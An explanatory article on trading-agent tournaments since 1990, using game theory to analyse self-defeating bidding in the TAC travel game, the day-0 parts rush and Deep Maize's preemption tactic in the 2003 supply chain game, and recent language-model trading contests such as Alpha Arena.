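# What trading-agent tournaments reveal about strategic behaviour among AI agents

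## What a trading-agent tournament is and what it can show

A trading agent is a program that makes offers and closes deals in a market without a person approving each one. It trades for a principal, the person or firm whose money is at stake. In a trading-agent tournament, organisers build a simulated market and publish its market rules, which set who may offer what, how prices form and how the organisers score the results. Teams write agents to fit those rules. The agents trade against one another with imaginary money over many games, and the team whose agent earns the most usually wins.

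Economists and computer scientists have run trading-agent tournaments since 1990, at first to understand auctions and later to improve the software as well. In experiments in 2025 and 2026, researchers had language model agents, which use a large language model to make decisions based on written instructions, trade with one another. The tournaments are one of the few precedents for what such agents might do to a market at scale. In them, independently written programs, each designed to make a profit for itself, traded in markets that recorded every offer and deal.

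### Six markets since 1990

Miller, Palmer and Rust (1992) started this line of tournaments with a series held at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico from March 1990. Their market was a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both announce prices and a deal closes when a buyer's price and a seller's price meet. The institute held a tournament because the auction was so complex that nobody had managed a formal game-theoretic analysis of it. In the continuous version, a trader would have to work out its best offer at every moment from all past offers and deals and the time remaining. The organisers asked students, economists, computer scientists and possibly even traders from the New York and Chicago exchanges for programs, and watched how the programs traded. Rust, Miller and Palmer (1994), in *Characterizing effective trading strategies*, compared 30 of them and found that a simple rule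 of thumb beat far more elaborate designs.

A decade later, Michael Wellman at the University of Michigan and Peter Wurman at North Carolina State led the group that set up the Trading Agent Competition (TAC). Santa Fe was an inspiration, as Wellman, Cheng and colleagues recount in *Trading Agents Competing* (2003). In TAC's first game, agents arranged travel for clients. In the 2002 version, each of eight agents had twelve minutes to put together trips for eight clients. Flight prices tended to rise as the game went on. Hotel rooms were sold by auction, sixteen per hotel per night, and the auctions closed in random order. Agents also traded entertainment tickets directly with one another. A flight was worth nothing to a client without a hotel room, so an agent had to bid in many auctions at once without knowing which it would win.

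TAC added a supply chain game in 2003. Six agents buy parts from eight suppliers, assemble personal computers and sell them to customers over 220 simulated days. They have 15 seconds to make each day's decisions, and they never see one another's orders or stocks, only the effects on prices and availability. In *Pushing the Limits of Rational Agents*, Collins, Ketter and Sadeh (2010) count more than 150 entries from 75 teams in 25 countries. The first year's tournament is the most closely studied, because a flaw in the suppliers' pricing rule set off a rush for parts on the opening day.

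In 2007, entrants to the market design game wrote the rules of a market instead of writing a trader. The platform supplied the traders, and the entrants' markets competed for their business, as Niu, Cai and colleagues describe in *What the 2007 TAC Market Design Game Tells Us*. In Power TAC, brokers bought electricity wholesale and sold it to simulated households and businesses. It ran pilot trials in 2012 and held finals every year from 2013 to 2022.

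The Supply Chain Management League, which has run since 2019 within the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), has no central market. Each agent manages a factory and negotiates every purchase and sale privately, one to one, with the agents of other factories. According to the official page, ANAC's *Supply Chain Management League*, the organisers announced the 2026 winners in Bremen in August and are preparing a 2027 edition for Kyoto.

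### Payoffs, best responses and a bad equilibrium

In all these markets, an agent's profit depends on what the other agents do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such situations, and one small example is enough to introduce its ideas.

Suppose two traders deal in the same share. Each can forecast its price from the company's prospects alone (fundamental trading), or can add rules that look for patterns in past prices (technical trading). Let their profits, in thousands of dollars, run as follows, with the first trader's figure first:

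| | Second trader: fundamentals only | Second trader: adds technical rules |
|---|---|---|
| **First trader: fundamentals only** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **First trader: adds technical rules** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each number is a payoff. A strategy profile lists the strategy each player is using, so this game has four profiles, one per cell. If the second trader sticks to fundamentals, the first trader earns 4 instead of 3 by adding technical rules. If the second trader has added them, the first earns 2 instead of 1 by adding them too. Technical trading is therefore the first trader's best response in both cases, meaning the strategy with the highest payoff given what the other player does. The game is symmetric, so the same is true for the second trader. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Only the bottom right cell qualifies, because in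 every other cell at least one trader could gain by adding technical rules.

Yet both traders would be better off in the top left cell, where each gets 3. Either would lose by going back to fundamentals alone, so both would have to change together. An equilibrium rules out gains only from one player changing alone, so it can still leave both players worse off than a joint change would. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma, and it can also occur with more than two players and with payoffs that aren't invented. *A Prisoner's Dilemma Causes Technical Trading* describes it in a simulated stock market, where each trader gains by adding technical rules whatever the others use, but all of them earn less once everyone has done so.

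The outcome changes if two technical traders wipe out each other's profits, so that the bottom right cell reads 0, 0. The best response to a technical trader is then to trade on fundamentals, since 1 beats 0, and there are two equilibria, each with one technical and one fundamental trader. In a third, mixed equilibrium, both traders choose at random. If the other trader goes technical with probability *p*, technical trading earns 4(1 − *p*) on average and fundamental trading earns 3(1 − *p*) + *p*. The two are equal at *p* = 1/2, where each trader can expect 2, again less than the 3 each would get if both traded on fundamentals.

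Real tournament games don't come with such a table, so researchers have to estimate the payoffs. The table for the supply chain game is somewhat smaller because the six agents start in identical positions and only the number using each strategy matters. Two strategies give seven distinct profiles, and three give 28. Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues estimated the payoffs by simulation in *Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*. They ran at least 30 games for each combination of two strategies, averaged the profits and looked for equilibria in the resulting table. Researchers call this method empirical game-theoretic analysis. Since one supply chain game takes about an hour, the method can compare only a handful of the enormous number of possible strategies, and an equilibrium among that handful might no longer be one if another strategy were added.

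### Who does the adapting

Players stay in an equilibrium once they reach it, but something has to move them towards it. In most of these tournaments, people did that by editing the agents' code.

Many supply chain agents adjusted within a game, updating their price models each simulated day from what they had managed to buy and sell. The teams made the larger changes of strategy between games. In 2003 the organisers released logs of every agent's actions after each game, and the Michigan team compiled dossiers on how its rivals bought parts. Between the first semi-final and the second the next morning, the team switched its agent to a strategy it had never tried against live competitors.

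The 2001 travel tournament gives a rough idea of how much revising an agent during the competition mattered. One simple agent stayed unchanged through the preliminary rounds while most teams kept revising theirs, and Wellman and colleagues saw its standing fall substantially. Teams made larger changes between years. Of the twelve teams from 2001 that returned in 2002, three entered complete rewrites by essentially different designers, and two others entered major redesigns.

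Teams in the Supply Chain Management League can watch the standings and upload new versions until the deadline. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results* that the 2025 entrants could also build on the code and technical reports of earlier agents, under rules unchanged from 2024. From 2020 to 2024, every finalist had been able to beat the previous year's winner. In 2025 this was no longer true in the simpler of the league's two tracks, where the 2024 winner was still the top performer. Perhaps the designers were running out of improvements under fixed rules, though one year is weak evidence.

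So tournament results reflect the behaviour of both the programs and their designers. A strategy could spread over days or months because people had read a log or a paper and rewritten their own agents. Language model agents may change strategy without a designer's involvement, which is one reason to be careful about applying tournament results to them.

### Tournaments as evidence

Estelle and colleagues gave four reasons for treating a tournament as a good source of data. Someone other than the investigator designs the game, which removes a common way of building the hoped-for result into an experiment. Entry is open, which brings in agents that no experimenter would have thought of. The game is complex because nobody has had to simplify it for theoretical analysis. And the market is a precisely specified program, so researchers can run it again with one thing changed and compare the results.

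Repeatability is probably the most valuable of the four, since real markets offer nothing like it. Niu and colleagues write that there is not much to learn from their game itself, and that its value lies in the strategies it leaves for later study. Researchers can examine an agent's logic and relate it to its results, or they can ignore the logic and run the agent against many different sets of competitors. Using the second method, Niu and colleagues found weaknesses in markets that had placed high in the competition.

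The people who write a tournament's rules sometimes also compete in it. The Michigan team played under rules written by others in 2003, when it entered a supply chain game designed by Carnegie Mellon University and the Swedish Institute of Computer Science. But Collins and two colleagues helped design or revise that game, and all three also contributed successful entries to it.

Entry was open, but nearly all of the 20 agents in the 2003 tournament came from universities, and their teams were competing for rank. Unlike a firm that simply wants profit, a team that wants to earn more than its rivals can gain from an action that lowers its own profit a little and theirs a lot. Some of the aggression seen in the tournaments may come from that incentive rather than from automated trading itself.

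Estelle and colleagues admit that a result from one simulated market may not hold in another. Even within one market, the raw results are hard to interpret. In the supply chain game, customer demand varies at random and affects everyone's profits, the agents differ in many ways at once, and a semi-final round in 2003 had only nine games. A ranking also depends on which other agents have entered. ATTac, one of the two best agents in the 2001 travel game, returned almost unchanged in 2002 and led the seeding rounds, but was eliminated in the semi-finals. Wellman and colleagues suspect that the other agents had improved, but they cannot rule out a technical fault.

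Measures of the whole market are somewhat easier to interpret. The same researchers compared the value that the 2002 travel agents produced for their clients with the most that a central planner with full information could have achieved. The agents reached 67% of that optimum in the qualifying round and 89% in the final. Part of the rise is due to selection, since only the better agents reached the final. Even the finalists did worse than an equal split of all the rooms and tickets among the eight agents, which would have reached 95% if each agent had then planned its own clients' trips.

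### Contests in which the agents barely meet

Everything so far assumes that the agents affect one another. Some of the best-known trading contests between language models do not meet that condition.

In October 2025 the start-up Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives on Hyperliquid, an outside exchange, in a contest called Alpha Arena. All six received the same instructions and the same kinds of market data. When the contest closed on 3 November, Alibaba's Qwen3 Max had $12,231, OpenAI's GPT-5 had $4,126, and four of the six had lost money, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

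This contest ranked the models and had a winner, but the models were trading with whoever else was on the exchange. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes one trade in which Anthropic's Claude held contracts on 0.62 bitcoin. Open contracts on the exchange covered about 25,459 bitcoin at the time, some 41,000 times as much. A position of that size has almost no effect on the prices that the other five models face. Each model's payoff depended on its own strategy and on the outside market, and hardly at all on its rivals' choices, so there was no game between them in the sense of the table above and no equilibrium to look for.

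The two kinds of contest differ in how much replacing one entrant would affect the others' results. In the supply chain game, the effect could be large because six agents buy from the same eight suppliers. It would be very small in Alpha Arena and in other tests of single models in real markets, such as Yu, Li and You's *LiveTradeBench* (2025) and the foreign exchange trials in HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026).

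Such contests can still show the habits of individual models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, rarely bet on falling prices. Nof1 found that all the models were highly sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and it lists prompt bias, small samples and a short run among the flaws of its first season.

A later season came closer to interaction between models. ThinkAdvisor (2026) describes four contests in which eight models traded US technology stocks for two weeks. In one of them, each model had information about how its rivals were doing. This information can change behaviour, since a model that has fallen behind may take bigger risks, but it doesn't let one model take a deal away from another. Grok 4.20 had the season's best result in that contest, making 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt. With one run per model, nobody can tell whether the information about rivals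 affected either trade count.

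## Strategies that fail once everyone adopts them

In the travel game that TAC ran in the summer of 2000, one strategy was the best available while only a few agents used it, but as more adopted it, they ruined one another's results. No model in Alpha Arena could have done this to the others by changing its strategy.

A self-defeating strategy makes money when few agents use it and loses money when most do, whereas a merely bad strategy loses money whatever the other agents do. ATTac-2000, which eventually won the 2000 tournament, had a fault of the second kind in the preliminary round. It waited until 50 seconds before the end of a game to buy its flights and place its serious hotel bids, so when the server was slow it bought flights but bid too late for the rooms. Its designers, Stone, Littman and colleagues, report in *ATTac-2000* (2011) that seven of its 88 preliminary games ended with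 a negative score, largely for this reason. They could find the fault in their own agent's results and fix it, but a self-defeating strategy is harder to catch because its results are good while it is rare.

It also differs from technical trading, which in the prisoner's dilemma above was the best response even when the other trader also used it.

### What a missing room is worth

As in the 2002 version, each of the eight agents had eight clients who wanted to visit Boston within a five-day period. A complete trip was worth $1,000, minus $100 for each day the client's arrival or departure was off the preferred date. The agent earned another $50 to $150 for putting the client in the Grand Hotel instead of Le Fleabag Inn, and more for entertainment. A trip that lacked a room for even one night was worth nothing.

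With two hotels and four nights, there were eight hotel auctions of 16 rooms each. The 16 highest bids in each auction won, and every winner paid the 16th-highest bid. Agents could not withdraw a hotel bid or resell a room.

Suppose a client wants to stay one night, the trip is worth $1,100, and the flights cost $650. Before buying the flights, the agent should pay at most $450 for the room. After buying them, it should be willing to pay up to $1,100, because it has spent the $650 whether or not it gets the room. Without the room it loses $650 on this client, while with a room at $1,000 it loses $550 (1,100 − 650 − 1,000 = −550). Stone and Greenwald (2000) point out in *The First International Trading Agent Competition* that an agent that wins the room at exactly its full value loses the price of the flights, the same amount it would lose by bidding less and missing the room. Bidding the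 full value is therefore the best it can do at that stage, even though the trip may end in a heavy loss.

Agents risk overpaying by more on longer stays. If an agent has every room for a trip except one, the missing room is worth as much as the whole trip, and the same reasoning applies to each room. ATTac-2000 bid the full value for every room it needed, so a three-night stay could in principle have cost over $3,000 for a trip worth little more than $1,000. Its designers could have divided the value among the nights, but then failing to win a single room would have wasted all the others, and TAC did not let agents bid for rooms as a package.

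The market rules of 2000 made it nearly impossible for an agent to avoid the trap by waiting for the hotel prices before it bought flights. Flight prices moved up or down at random by up to $10 at a time, so on average it cost nothing to wait, and most agents bought flights late in the game. TAC could close a hotel auction early if bidding stopped, but agents kept most of the auctions open until the end with small bids. The agents therefore committed themselves to flights and rooms at almost the same moment. Greenwald and Stone observe in *Autonomous Bidding Agents in the Trading Agent Competition* (2001) that this usually turned an open auction with rising prices into a sealed-bid one, in which nobody learns the others' bids in time to react.

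### The sixteenth high bid

Suppose an auction for 16 rooms has 15 bids at $1,000 and the next-highest bid is $50. Every winner pays the 16th-highest bid, which is $50, so the agents that bid $1,000 have secured their rooms for very little. If one more bid of $1,000 arrives, the 16th-highest bid becomes $1,000, and the total bill for the 16 rooms rises from $800 to $16,000.

Agents had no warning of this jump because TAC's server showed them only the current 16th-highest bid. In this example, that bid is $50 whether there are 15 bids of $1,000 above it or none.

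One agent cannot cause the jump, because it has eight clients and needs at most eight rooms in any auction. Two agents could cause it only if all 16 of their clients stayed in the same hotel on the same night. There are ten possible combinations of arrival and departure day, and six of them include the second night. If the ten are equally likely, the chance that all 16 clients want a room that night is 0.6 to the power of 16, or about one in 3,500, and they would still all have to be in the same hotel. Three agents have 24 clients, and only 16 of them need to be in the same hotel on the same night. Stone and Littman's team found that prices almost never jumped in games with fewer than three agents bidding around $1,000.

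On the same assumption, the 64 clients in a game would want about 38 rooms on each of the two middle nights, but the two hotels together had only 32 a night. The clients would want only about 26 rooms on each of the first and last nights. In the finals, the Grand Hotel's middle nights were indeed the most contested.

### How high bidding spread

Twenty-two teams entered, and each agent played roughly 80 games in a week-long preliminary round. Few agents bid the full value of a missing room. Those that did always won the rooms they bid on, paid far less than they had bid, and generally beat their competitors.

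TAC released the record of transactions after every game, so the other teams could see what was working. Most of them, including ATTac's designers, switched to high bidding for the semi-finals and finals in Boston on 8 July. Many games then had more than 16 high bids for the same rooms, and many scores were negative. Early buying of parts later spread in much the same way among teams in the 2003 supply chain game.

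Each team had copied the strategy with the best record. But that record came from games with few high bidders, and the teams made such games rare by copying the strategy. More preliminary games with few high bidders would only have given the teams more reason to switch to it.

### How ATTac-2000 won

ATTac's designers kept the high bids and changed how the agent chose which rooms to bid on. At each step, ATTac-2000 worked out the most profitable set of trips for its clients at given prices. Displayed hotel prices stayed low until the last moments, so the agent planned with a forecast of the closing price whenever the forecast was higher. To make these forecasts, the designers sorted the eight hotel auctions into four groups, pairing each hotel's first and last nights and its two middle nights. They gave each group a starting estimate, which the agent adjusted as auctions closed during the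 tournament.

It used the forecasts only when at least three agents in a game had a history of high bidding. It checked this by downloading the list of participants from the tournament's web page and comparing it with a database of past bids. Some people at the event questioned whether this was ethical. The check made little difference because every game of the finals had several high bidders.

In one game in the finals, for example, this planning led ATTac-2000 to send four of its eight clients home a day earlier than they wanted, at a penalty of $100 each. Each time, it dropped one of the contested middle nights. It scored 4,154 in that game, when 3,000 to 4,000 was a good score.

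The eight finalists' averages over the 13 games of the semi-finals and finals were as follows.

| Agent | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ATTac-2000 | 3,398 | 443 |
| RoxyBot | 3,283 | 545 |
| Aster | 3,068 | 493 |
| UmbcTAC | 3,051 | 1,123 |
| ALTA | 2,198 | 1,328 |
| DAIHard | 1,873 | 1,657 |
| RiskPro | 1,570 | 1,607 |
| T1 | 1,167 | 1,593 |

ATTac-2000's lead is too small to prove much, and Stone and Greenwald call the top four a statistical tie. The standard deviations are stronger evidence, because the top three all had some way of avoiding expensive rooms and their scores varied far less than those of the other five. Some of ATTac-2000's consistency came from repairing its late bids, though. In the early games, hotel prices stayed surprisingly low and ATTac-2000 did about as well as the other leading agents. It pulled ahead at the end, when some popular rooms closed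 at over $400.

Refusing to bid high probably did not solve the problem either. RiskPro never bid above $250 in the games for which ATTac's designers plotted its bids, and it finished seventh.

### Tests with two to seven high bidders

Thirteen games among changing agents could not isolate the effect of the forecasts, so Stone and colleagues ran ATTac-2000 against two altered versions of itself. Like ATTac-2000, the "high-bidder" bid the full value of a room, but it planned with the displayed prices instead of forecasts. The "low-bidder" also planned with the displayed prices, and bid only $50 above them. In each test, ATTac-2000 played 14 to 282 games against seven of these rivals in varying proportions. The table gives its average lead over each type. The last column, calculated from the other two, compares the high-bidders with the low-bidders in the same games.

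| High-bidders among the seven rivals | ATTac-2000's lead over a high-bidder | ATTac-2000's lead over a low-bidder | High-bidder compared with low-bidder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 209 | 2,710 | +2,501 |
| 3 | 5,067 | 3,639 | −1,428 |
| 4 | 10,005 | 4,015 | −5,990 |
| 5 | 10,310 | 2,650 | −7,660 |
| 6 | 10,679 | 1,389 | −9,290 |
| 7 | 9,526 | – | – |

High bidding beats low bidding by about 2,500 points a game when two agents bid high. It becomes the worse choice once a third agent does the same, and the gap widens with each additional high bidder. This reversal occurs where it would be expected from the number of clients.

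These figures are leads rather than scores, but they imply that the high-bidders lost heavily. If ATTac-2000 had scored as much as 4,000 against seven high-bidders, each would still have lost about $5,500 a game. ATTac-2000's average score tended to fall as high-bidders were added, so the high-bidders probably lost even more.

The forecasts did no detectable harm when there was no danger. The lead of 209 with two high-bidders is the only lead in the table that is not statistically significant. However, a single team wrote all three agents, and Wellman, Greenwald and colleagues warn in *The 2001 Trading Agent Competition* (2002) that such experiments are fragile because an agent's success depends on its rivals' strategies. The tests are good evidence about high bidding, which many teams had adopted independently, but weaker evidence that ATTac-2000 would beat agents its designers had not thought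 of.

### Eight copies of the winner

The table does not include a line-up of eight copies of ATTac-2000. The agent's designers say that all eight would favour the same rooms and consistently get large negative scores.

The eight copies would presumably see the same closing prices and so make the same forecasts. If these put a certain night at $400 in the Grand Hotel and $100 in Le Fleabag Inn, all eight would move clients to Le Fleabag Inn. Its rooms would then attract more than 16 high bids, and the price would jump there instead. Such a forecast is reliable only while few agents act on it. If this reasoning is right, the strategy that beat high bidding also fails once every agent adopts it, for a similar reason.

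The designers report no test of this, and "consistently" may be too strong. After several ruinous games, the forecasts would be high for every popular room, so the copies would shorten trips, which would reduce demand. Their clients would also differ. The copies might swing from one hotel to the other and lose badly only in some games. But they seem unlikely to settle on a good outcome, because a forecast of $400 could be the average of games in which the room closed near $50 and others in which it closed near $1,000, and an agent given only the average can't distinguish between them.

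The problem comes from the shared forecast, not from crude design, so it might recur among agents that run on the same language model.

RoxyBot and Aster, which finished second and third, used a method that would still work if every agent adopted it. They assumed that each additional room of the same kind would cost more than the last, because their own bids would push up the price. In *Price Prediction in a Trading Agent Competition* (2011), Wellman, Reeves and colleagues describe a simple version that the Swedish agent sics used in 2002. For the middle nights, sics multiplied the estimated price by 1.25 for every additional room. If the first room costs $100, the fourth costs about $195 and the eighth about $477. An agent that plans with such prices will take a few rooms on a popular night and move its remaining clients to the other hotel or to other dates.

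If everyone does this, there may be nearly enough rooms for all the clients. All ten combinations of dates are equally likely, so a client wants two nights on average. The 64 clients therefore want 128 room-nights, which is exactly the number on sale in the eight auctions of 16 rooms each. Only the middle nights are short of rooms, and spreading demand moves clients away from them.

When rivals bid low, popular rooms are cheap, but an agent that spreads demand still gives up $100 for every day it moves a client and up to $150 for passing up the better hotel. ATTac-2000 would respond to the low closing prices by going back to the best rooms. ATTac's designers accept that spreading demand is safer if everyone does it, and they present the choice as a trade-off. The three agents' scores in the tournament were too close to show which method is better.

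### The rules of 2001

For 2001, TAC's organisers introduced the rising flight prices and random hotel closings used in the later game. Agents that waited to buy flights now paid more, and the hotel auctions closed one at a time, the first after four minutes and the last after eleven. The organisers also distributed entertainment tickets less evenly to encourage trade.

The random closings addressed the problem most directly. Any auction might be the next to close, so an agent had to make serious bids in all of them early. The displayed prices became informative, and an agent that saw one room becoming expensive could still look for another. But the organisers kept the 16th-price rule and the ban on resale, and an incomplete trip was still worth nothing, so sixteen bids of $1,000 would have the same effect as before.

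Stone, Schapire and colleagues (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Bidding Based on Learned Density Models in Simultaneous, Interacting Auctions*, tested one such strategy with an agent called EarlyBidder. It planned all its trips from average past prices, bought its flights in the opening moments, bid $1,001 for every room it needed and never revised a bid. A single EarlyBidder averaged 2,869 against seven copies of another agent, ATTac-2001, which scored between 2,494 and 2,614. When seven EarlyBidders played one ATTac-2001, each EarlyBidder scored −4,880. Its clients' trips were worth almost the same in both cases (10,079 and 9,870), but their net cost rose from about $7,200 to $14,750.

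The seven copies of ATTac-2001, by contrast, did each other little harm. They too predicted prices from shared data, but they kept revising their hotel bids as auctions closed, so they could give up on a room before its price rose too high. The copies were not quite identical, because the experimenters had set them to wait for different lengths of time before buying flights. Even so, the result suggests that identical agents are much less likely to harm each other when they can see the effect of their common choice and still have time to change it.

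The 2002 tournament fits this reading. Of the 16 teams that answered a survey by Wellman and colleagues, 13 had their agents predict hotel prices. At least five of the eight finalists started from averages of past prices, much as ATTac-2000 had. All eight scored more than 3,000 points on average in the finals.

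## How agents exploited a pricing rule in the 2003 supply chain tournament

In the first supply chain tournament, in the summer of 2003, agents hurt one another by buying too many cheap parts, whereas in the travel game they had done so by overpaying for the last few hotel rooms. The suppliers' pricing formula made every part half price on the first day of each game, regardless of the size of the order. By August, most agents were ordering months of supplies on that first day, before they knew how many computers customers would want.

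This was loophole exploitation, which means profiting from a permitted action that defeats the purpose of the market rules. The suppliers in 2003 quoted exactly the prices that the published formula gives, so the agents were not using a software bug. An agent would have profited from a bug if the tournament's server had mistakenly paid it twice for one order, because the published rules provided for only one payment. The agents were not cheating either, as a team would have been if it had broken into the server to read its rivals' orders.

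Ordinary good play and loophole exploitation are both within the rules, but only good play serves the rules' purpose. An agent that stocks up on memory when memory is cheap is doing what a supply chain game should reward. People can disagree about what a market is for, but the organisers of this one stated its purpose in writing. Collins and colleagues wanted the game to reward careful risk management, and to encourage strategic behaviour while being free of "unintended exploitable weaknesses". They concede that the original design gave agents several unintended ways to manipulate the game.

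The difference between normal purchasing and exploiting the rule is still one of degree. Buying a fortnight's parts at a discount would have been normal, but an agent that bought most of a year's parts on the first day skipped many of the decisions the organisers had built the game to test. Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman, in *An Analysis of the 2004 Supply Chain Management Trading Agent Competition*, complain that the emphasis on early buying distracted from problems such as scheduling the factory, pricing offers to customers and adjusting stocks as new information arrived.

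### Six factories and eight suppliers

The six agents assemble personal computers (PCs), each from a processor, a motherboard, memory and a hard disk. Ten types of part combine into 16 PC models. Each of the eight suppliers makes two types of part, so there are 16 production lines. Each type of processor comes from one supplier, and every other type of part comes from two. A line makes about 500 parts a day, so the suppliers together can supply parts for about 2,000 PCs a day.

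Customers ask for between 840 and 3,360 PCs a day on average, depending on the state of demand. Demand starts at a random level and drifts, often staying very high or very low for long stretches. Each customer names the most it will pay, between 75% and 125% of the combined base prices of the parts, and buys from the agent with the lowest offer. Anything an agent has not sold by the end of the game is worth nothing.

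To buy parts, an agent sends a supplier a request for quotes that specifies a quantity and a delivery date. It can send each supplier up to ten requests a day, ranked by priority. The supplier picks an agent at random, takes the top request on that agent's list, prepares an offer and reserves the capacity to fulfil it. It repeats this until no requests remain. If the supplier cannot deliver the full quantity on time, it offers a smaller quantity on the requested date, the full quantity at a later date, or both. The agent can accept only one of these alternatives. Offers arrive the next day, and the agent must accept or decline them immediately.

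Kiekintveld, Wellman and colleagues, in *Value-Driven Procurement in the TAC Supply Chain Game*, give the formula by which the suppliers set their prices:

price = base price × (1 − 0.5 × available capacity ÷ nominal capacity)

Nominal capacity is 500 parts for every day until delivery. Available capacity is what the supplier has not yet promised. Suppose a part has a base price of $100 and is due in 100 days. Nominal capacity is then 50,000 parts.

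| State of the order book | Available capacity | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0, nothing promised | 50,000 | 100 × (1 − 0.5 × 1) = $50 |
| Half promised | 25,000 | 100 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = $75 |
| Nearly all promised | 1,000 | 100 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.02) = $99 |

The price could never be lower than on day 0, when every order book was empty. Pardoe and Stone (2004), in *TacTex-03*, their account of the University of Texas agent, point out that every request sent that day would bring an offer at half the base price. The formula had no term for order size, so a buyer of 8,000 parts paid no more for each than a buyer of eight. Since customers would pay at least 75% of the base price, an agent with half-price parts could expect a profit on every PC unless the market was heavily oversupplied.

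### The race for parts

TacTex was the first agent to act on this. In its first game of the qualifying round, in June, it asked every supplier for 8,000 of each part, or 16 days' output of a production line. It won the round with an average profit of $33.65 million, more than twice the runner-up's, and Estelle and colleagues think its early buying probably contributed. Jackaroo, an agent from the University of Western Sydney, spread its large orders over the first seven days.

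In the first seeding round, from 7 to 11 July, at least five successful agents ordered very large quantities on day 0 and very little afterwards. A week later most of the field was buying aggressively on day 0, including all nine agents that finished above Deep Maize, the University of Michigan's entry. Nobody mentioned the tactic on the tournament's message boards. The Michigan team suspected that the others had recognised the strategic value of buying on day 0, and also kept quiet.

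Early buying spread so fast partly because it made waiting more expensive. Suppose all six agents order 8,000 parts from each line on day 0, for delivery as soon as possible. Together they take 48,000 of the 50,000 parts each line can make in 100 days. An agent that asks the next day for delivery within those 100 days pays about 98% of the base price instead of 50%. Pardoe and Stone write that early buying forced other agents to consider doing the same.

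The orders also grew, and by the final rounds TacTex was asking each supplier for 8,800, 4,400, 2,200, 1,100 and 550 of each part, or 17,050 in all. Six agents that accepted such quantities in full would have used 93% of the suppliers' nominal capacity for the entire game. TacTex's designers chose these sizes so that the agent could accept whichever combination came closest to what it needed. The agent picked the combination on the second day, when it could estimate demand roughly from the first customer requests.

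However, one day's requests are a poor guide to demand over the next seven months. In the semi-final heat with the heaviest early buying, the agents ordered enough parts for about 283,000 PCs at the start of an average game. If demand stays at its minimum, customers ask for only about 185,000 in the whole game. The agents cannot return the surplus, which will be worthless on the last day, so they gain by selling a PC at almost any price. The money is already committed, as it is with flights in the travel game, but here the agents undercut one another instead of outbidding each other.

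*Analysis and Design of Supply-Driven Strategies in TAC SCM* (Ketter, Kryzhnyaya and colleagues, 2004) compares two games played under the 2003 pricing rule. In one, customers sent about 300 requests a day, and each of the six agents made between $7.89 million and $31.23 million. In the other, customers sent about 99 requests a day, and each agent lost between $10.43 million and $39.83 million. Most of the PCs in the low-demand game sold for far less than 75% of the base price of their parts.

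Luck on the first day mattered too. If six agents each request 8,800 parts from the same line and the supplier handles the requests in turn, the first agent gets its delivery after about 18 days and the last after about 106. TacTex once received an offer of 8,800 parts for delivery a few days before the end of the game. A PC needs four kinds of part, so lacking any one of them is enough to stop production.

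Kiekintveld and colleagues call this a "lottery effect". Ketter's team looked for it in 40 games from October 2003. The correlation between an agent's first-day orders and its final bank balance was 0.54 in the 20 games with the highest demand and −0.32 in the 20 with the lowest. The negative correlation presumably arose because agents that received poor offers on the first day ended up with smaller stocks. The team concludes that the suppliers' first replies were enough to predict the winner of a high-demand game. That seems too strong, since a correlation of 0.54 accounts for less than a third of the variation in the balances.

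### A request for 85,000 parts

The race was especially bad for Deep Maize because its designers had built it for steady trading. Kiekintveld, Wellman and colleagues describe in *Distributed Feedback Control for Decision Making on Supply Chains* how it re-estimated demand every day from customers' requests. It then adjusted its purchases and PC prices to keep its stock near a target. Such forecasts lose much of their value when agents buy most of their parts before the first customer request arrives.

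The Michigan team had noticed the incentive to buy early when it read the rules. In the preliminary rounds it deliberately treated day 0 like any other day to avoid encouraging other teams to buy early, and it finished tenth of 18 in the second seeding round. It then decided that the only way to stop the rush was preemption, which here meant tying up the supply its rivals wanted so that they couldn't carry out their strategy.

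1. On day 0, Deep Maize asks each supplier for 85,000 units of each part that the supplier makes, for delivery by day 30. This is 170 days' output, so the supplier cannot possibly meet the date.
2. The supplier prepares two offers. One is for whatever it can deliver by day 30, which is at most 14,000 units, because two of the 30 days go on negotiation and shipping. The other is for all 85,000 units on about day 172. The supplier reserves capacity until then.
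3. Any request that the supplier considers afterwards finds no free capacity before day 172, when the game has only 48 days left to run. The rival that sent it gets an offer too late to be of much use.
4. The next day, Deep Maize accepts the smaller offer and thereby rejects the larger one. The supplier can sell the reserved capacity again, but the half-price day is over.

The block lasted only a day, but prices had risen by the time it ended. In the finals, the four agents that bought parts on days 1 and 2 paid on average between 66% and 85% of the base price.

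It was also far from complete, because suppliers considered requests in random order and any that came up before Deep Maize's went through as usual. If rivals had already taken more than 50 days of a line's capacity, the supplier could not offer the 85,000 units because too little of the game remained to make them. The finalists' purchases suggest that suppliers often considered rivals' requests first. Deep Maize bought an average of only about 4,400 parts per line on day 0, well short of the possible 14,000, and the other finalists still placed between a fifth and all of their orders that day.

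By the definition above, preemption was also loophole exploitation, and perhaps a clearer case than the buying it was supposed to stop. The agents that rushed for parts intended to use them, whereas Deep Maize requested at least 71,000 parts per line that it would never accept, to keep them from other agents for a day. The rules did not prohibit this, but it defeats the purpose of a request for quotes, which is to find out what a supplier would charge for goods the buyer may want.

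The game's designers discussed such requests at length while writing the rules and added a reputation penalty. When an agent refuses a supplier's offers, the supplier gives that agent's future requests lower priority.

The penalty did not deter the Michigan team because it could only take effect after day 0, and by then preemption had already succeeded. The team reasoned that lower priority would matter less later, because most agents were concentrating on the first day and there would be less competition for the same parts afterwards. Prices in the finals support this reasoning. From day 3 onwards, Deep Maize paid 63% of the base price on average, the same as Brown University's Botticelli. RedAgent from McGill University paid 68%, TacTex 72% and PackaTAC from North Carolina State University 80%.

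### The semi-finals and the final

The last rounds took place in Acapulco from 11 to 13 August. The Michigan team held preemption back in the first semi-final because it was confident of finishing among the top six of nine in its heat without it. Deep Maize instead bought a moderate amount early and finished fourth, while its rivals bought even more than before.

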